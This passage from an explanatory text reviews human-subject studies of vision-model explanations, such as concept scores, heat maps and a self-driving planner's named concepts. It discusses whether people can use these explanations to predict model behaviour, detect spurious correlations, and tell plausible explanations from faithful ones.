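Explanations can also make people trust a model too much. *HIVE* (2021) tested four explanation methods in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. The methods showed heat maps or similar image patches instead of lists of concepts. The explanations led participants to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and participants couldn't use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

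### Predicting what a model will do

Prediction has the advantage that researchers can compare each answer with the model's output. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, concept explanations hardly improved people's predictions. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) reported more encouraging results in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They added a layer of named concepts to the network that plans a car's movements, and showed the concepts' probabilities to an experienced safety driver.

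At one spot, the car always braked next to a traffic cone, so the driver assumed it was reacting to the cone. The display showed the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaking shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still braked there and the concept became active again. The concept correctly explained the planner's behaviour, even though the driver's mistaken theory was more natural.

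Before the researchers removed the cone, the driver's theory had predicted the braking as well as the explanation did. Correct predictions on ordinary inputs therefore don't show that someone understands the model. A prediction task should include inputs for which the competing theories lead to different predictions, such as the same road without the cone.

Kenny and colleagues also simulated this and two other incidents for 120 people online. One group saw the concept explanations, and a control group saw generic ones. Both groups then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken theory. Average agreement was much lower with the concept explanations (3.37) than with the generic ones (5.46). But a specific false explanation might have changed people's minds just as easily. Showing a third group a plausible but false concept could have tested whether people respond to the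 truth of an explanation or only to having an alternative to the driver's theory.

### Can people find a spurious concept?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in image classifiers by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same signal to images of other classes switched its prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

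Their user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They saw heat maps, concept scores from Kim and colleagues' sensitivity test, influential training images or no explanation. The table shows the median ratings.

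| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed participants who saw concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint of 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't already know what to look for. This conclusion is slightly too strong for concept scores and heat maps, since uninformed participants who saw them rated the faulty model one point below the normal one. These participants seem to have had some doubts about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it.

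Even a perfectly attentive person would have missed some of the faults. In a separate analysis of models that estimate age from hand x-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores of ordinary medical concepts for normal and faulty models. A statistical test couldn't tell the two sets of scores apart unless the researchers included a concept for the planted signal. Concepts for the tag and the stripes revealed the fault, but the blurred background was hard to detect even with its own concept. Heat maps also caused false alarms, often highlighting the tag in models that didn't rely on it.

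A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals. Its evidence comes from an automatic measure of how well explanations reveal a fault, not from a study of people. Both findings can be true, because an explanation may contain traces of a fault that people overlook.

More recently, Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people object when a model uses something irrelevant. Their 59 participants saw photos of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. The explanation for each verdict was five more photos that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Five photos with the same background as the original suggested that the AI used the background, while varied backgrounds suggested that it ignored them. Participants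 rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five photos | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person is doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rightly preferred the AI to keep track of the three relevant features. They should also have rated the AI higher when the background varied, since an AI that relies on one setting may fail in another, but there was no significant difference. Forty participants had no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background, and only five preferred varied ones, although an instruction video had warned them that overly similar photos raise doubts about whether an AI will cope with other images. When the distance from the tracks varied, participants preferred the same background.

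Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have asked whether the background matters for danger, which is an easier question than whether the AI used it. Because the background doesn't matter for danger, they ignored it. In the kitchen example, someone making this mistake would dismiss "chef" as an error in the list without considering whether the classifier depends on it.

The participants were mostly novices in a laboratory, and all the photos came from one railway testing facility. Some participants may have assumed that the backgrounds repeated because the collection was small. Müller and Klausing also cite studies in which concept explanations did help people detect biases. Those studies typically used a single, easily isolated cue, such as a watermark on a medical scan. People seem to find spurious concepts most reliably when they already suspect the cue and it is visible and separate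 from the rest of the image.

### Plausibility is not faithfulness

A rating can depend only on what the rater sees. Suppose two classifiers label the same photo "kitchen", and both labels are explained by the concepts stove, sink and pan. The first classifier relies on those objects, while the second relies on the fluorescent ceiling light. Raters see the same photo and list in both cases, so even a large group of careful raters would have no basis for rating the explanations differently, although only the first is faithful.

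*ConceptSMILE* (2026) describes this risk for medical images, where an explanation can seem clinically meaningful even when the model partly uses information outside the named concept. It addresses the risk by changing the input in controlled ways and checking whether the explanation remains accurate, faithful and stable.

People can also reject a correct explanation. Someone who compared "approaching stopped vehicle" with the empty road would have marked the concept as wrong. There was no stopped vehicle, but the concept explained why the car braked. If researchers choose explanation methods by how convincing people find their explanations, they will tend to reject the explanations that reveal a fault in the model.

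An implausible explanation doesn't prove that the model is at fault. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* treats irrelevant concepts as a sign of spurious reasoning, but some may come from the explanation method. Neither a person nor a language model, which that paper uses as the judge, can tell from plausibility alone whether the model is strange or the explanation is poor.

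A common reply, and a good one, is that explanations are for people, so their usefulness to people should be part of the target. A complete table of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a driver, while imperfect concepts can be very useful. In Kenny and colleagues' tests on recorded driving data, the planner's concepts had a precision of only 23% but still helped the driver.

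In one test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the planner hadn't taken the cyclist into account, and that a separate, rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

But these successes depended on the explanations being faithful. The driver would have found "traffic cone" more plausible than "approaching stopped vehicle", but that explanation would have confirmed a mistake. The reply therefore supports studies of what people can do with an explanation, such as predicting the model's behaviour or finding its faults, much more than studies of whether people like or trust the explanation.

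### Disagreement, expertise and concepts without a word

An average rating can hide disagreement about a concept. If ten people all give it a 3 out of 5, they agree that it is mediocre. If five give it a 1 and five give it a 5, the average is still 3, but they probably understood the concept or the question differently. Researchers should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate several criteria on fine scales, because their ratings can differ greatly when the criteria are vague. It also objects that HIVE hid the activation values and sorted the explanations by class, so participants didn't see how the model combined them. Yes-or-no questions with a written rule are easier to answer consistently, but they lose information about borderline cases.

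Some disagreement remains because the concept is vague. Nizan and colleagues interpret one of their groups of images as "heroic figure in an otherworldly atmosphere". People could understand that phrase and still disagree about many photos. Asking the same people again would show how much of the disagreement comes from careless answers. If they repeat their answers and still disagree with one another, the share of people who would apply the concept to a photo is a more accurate label than a forced yes or no.

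In specialised fields, the raters also need to know the subject. Anyone can see a hospital tag on an x-ray, but it takes medical knowledge to decide whether a faint shadow is a symptom or an artefact. Expertise can also change which features count as irrelevant. Müller and Klausing point out that train drivers can judge danger partly from the surroundings, which most of their participants probably couldn't do. The background was irrelevant in their photos, but it might matter on a working railway.

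Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee an understanding of the model, though. The safety driver had plenty of experience with self-driving cars and still misunderstood why this one had stopped. An expert's opinion on whether a traffic cone is a good reason to brake is not evidence of whether the planner reacts to cones.

People may also recognise a pattern without having a word for it. In Wittenmayer and colleagues' naming task, participants could answer "NA" if no name was possible. That answer can mean that the images have nothing in common, or that they share something the participant can't name in one or two words, such as "a dog jumping for a frisbee", an example from Nizan and colleagues. Having participants both rate the consistency of each concept and name it would separate the two cases. If a concept gets a high consistency rating but many "NA" answers, people probably see the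 pattern but lack a word for it.

Researchers could also test such concepts without using words. They could show people several images that activate a feature, then two new images, and ask which of the two also activates it. If people usually choose correctly, they have learned something about when the feature activates, whether or not they can name it. The two new images should be similar, such as a kitchen with a chef and a kitchen without one, because people could choose correctly between a kitchen and a beach without understanding the feature.

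### What human ratings can and cannot validate

| Claim | Can ratings validate it? |
|---|---|
| A visible concept is in the photo | Yes, with a clear rule and raters who know the subject |
| The images that activate a concept have something in common | Yes, if unrelated images receive much lower ratings |
| A concept's name fits | Yes, but only for the range of images that people saw |
| A concept belongs to the class | Yes, because this depends on what people mean by the class |
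| The classification is correct | Not from the list of concepts alone |
| The model relies on a concept | No, someone has to change the concept and rerun the model |
| The concept set includes everything the model uses | No, raters can't see what is missing |
| People can use the explanation | No, this needs a task with answers that researchers can check |

Human judgement can work well alongside a model's weights if the weights are used to show which concepts the model relies on and people decide which it should rely on. In a user study described in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants see the concepts that a bottleneck relied on, including possible spurious ones that the researchers planted, and mark those that seem irrelevant to the class. Because the researchers warn participants about shortcuts, such as recognising wolves by the snow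 around them, success wouldn't show that people notice such faults unprompted.
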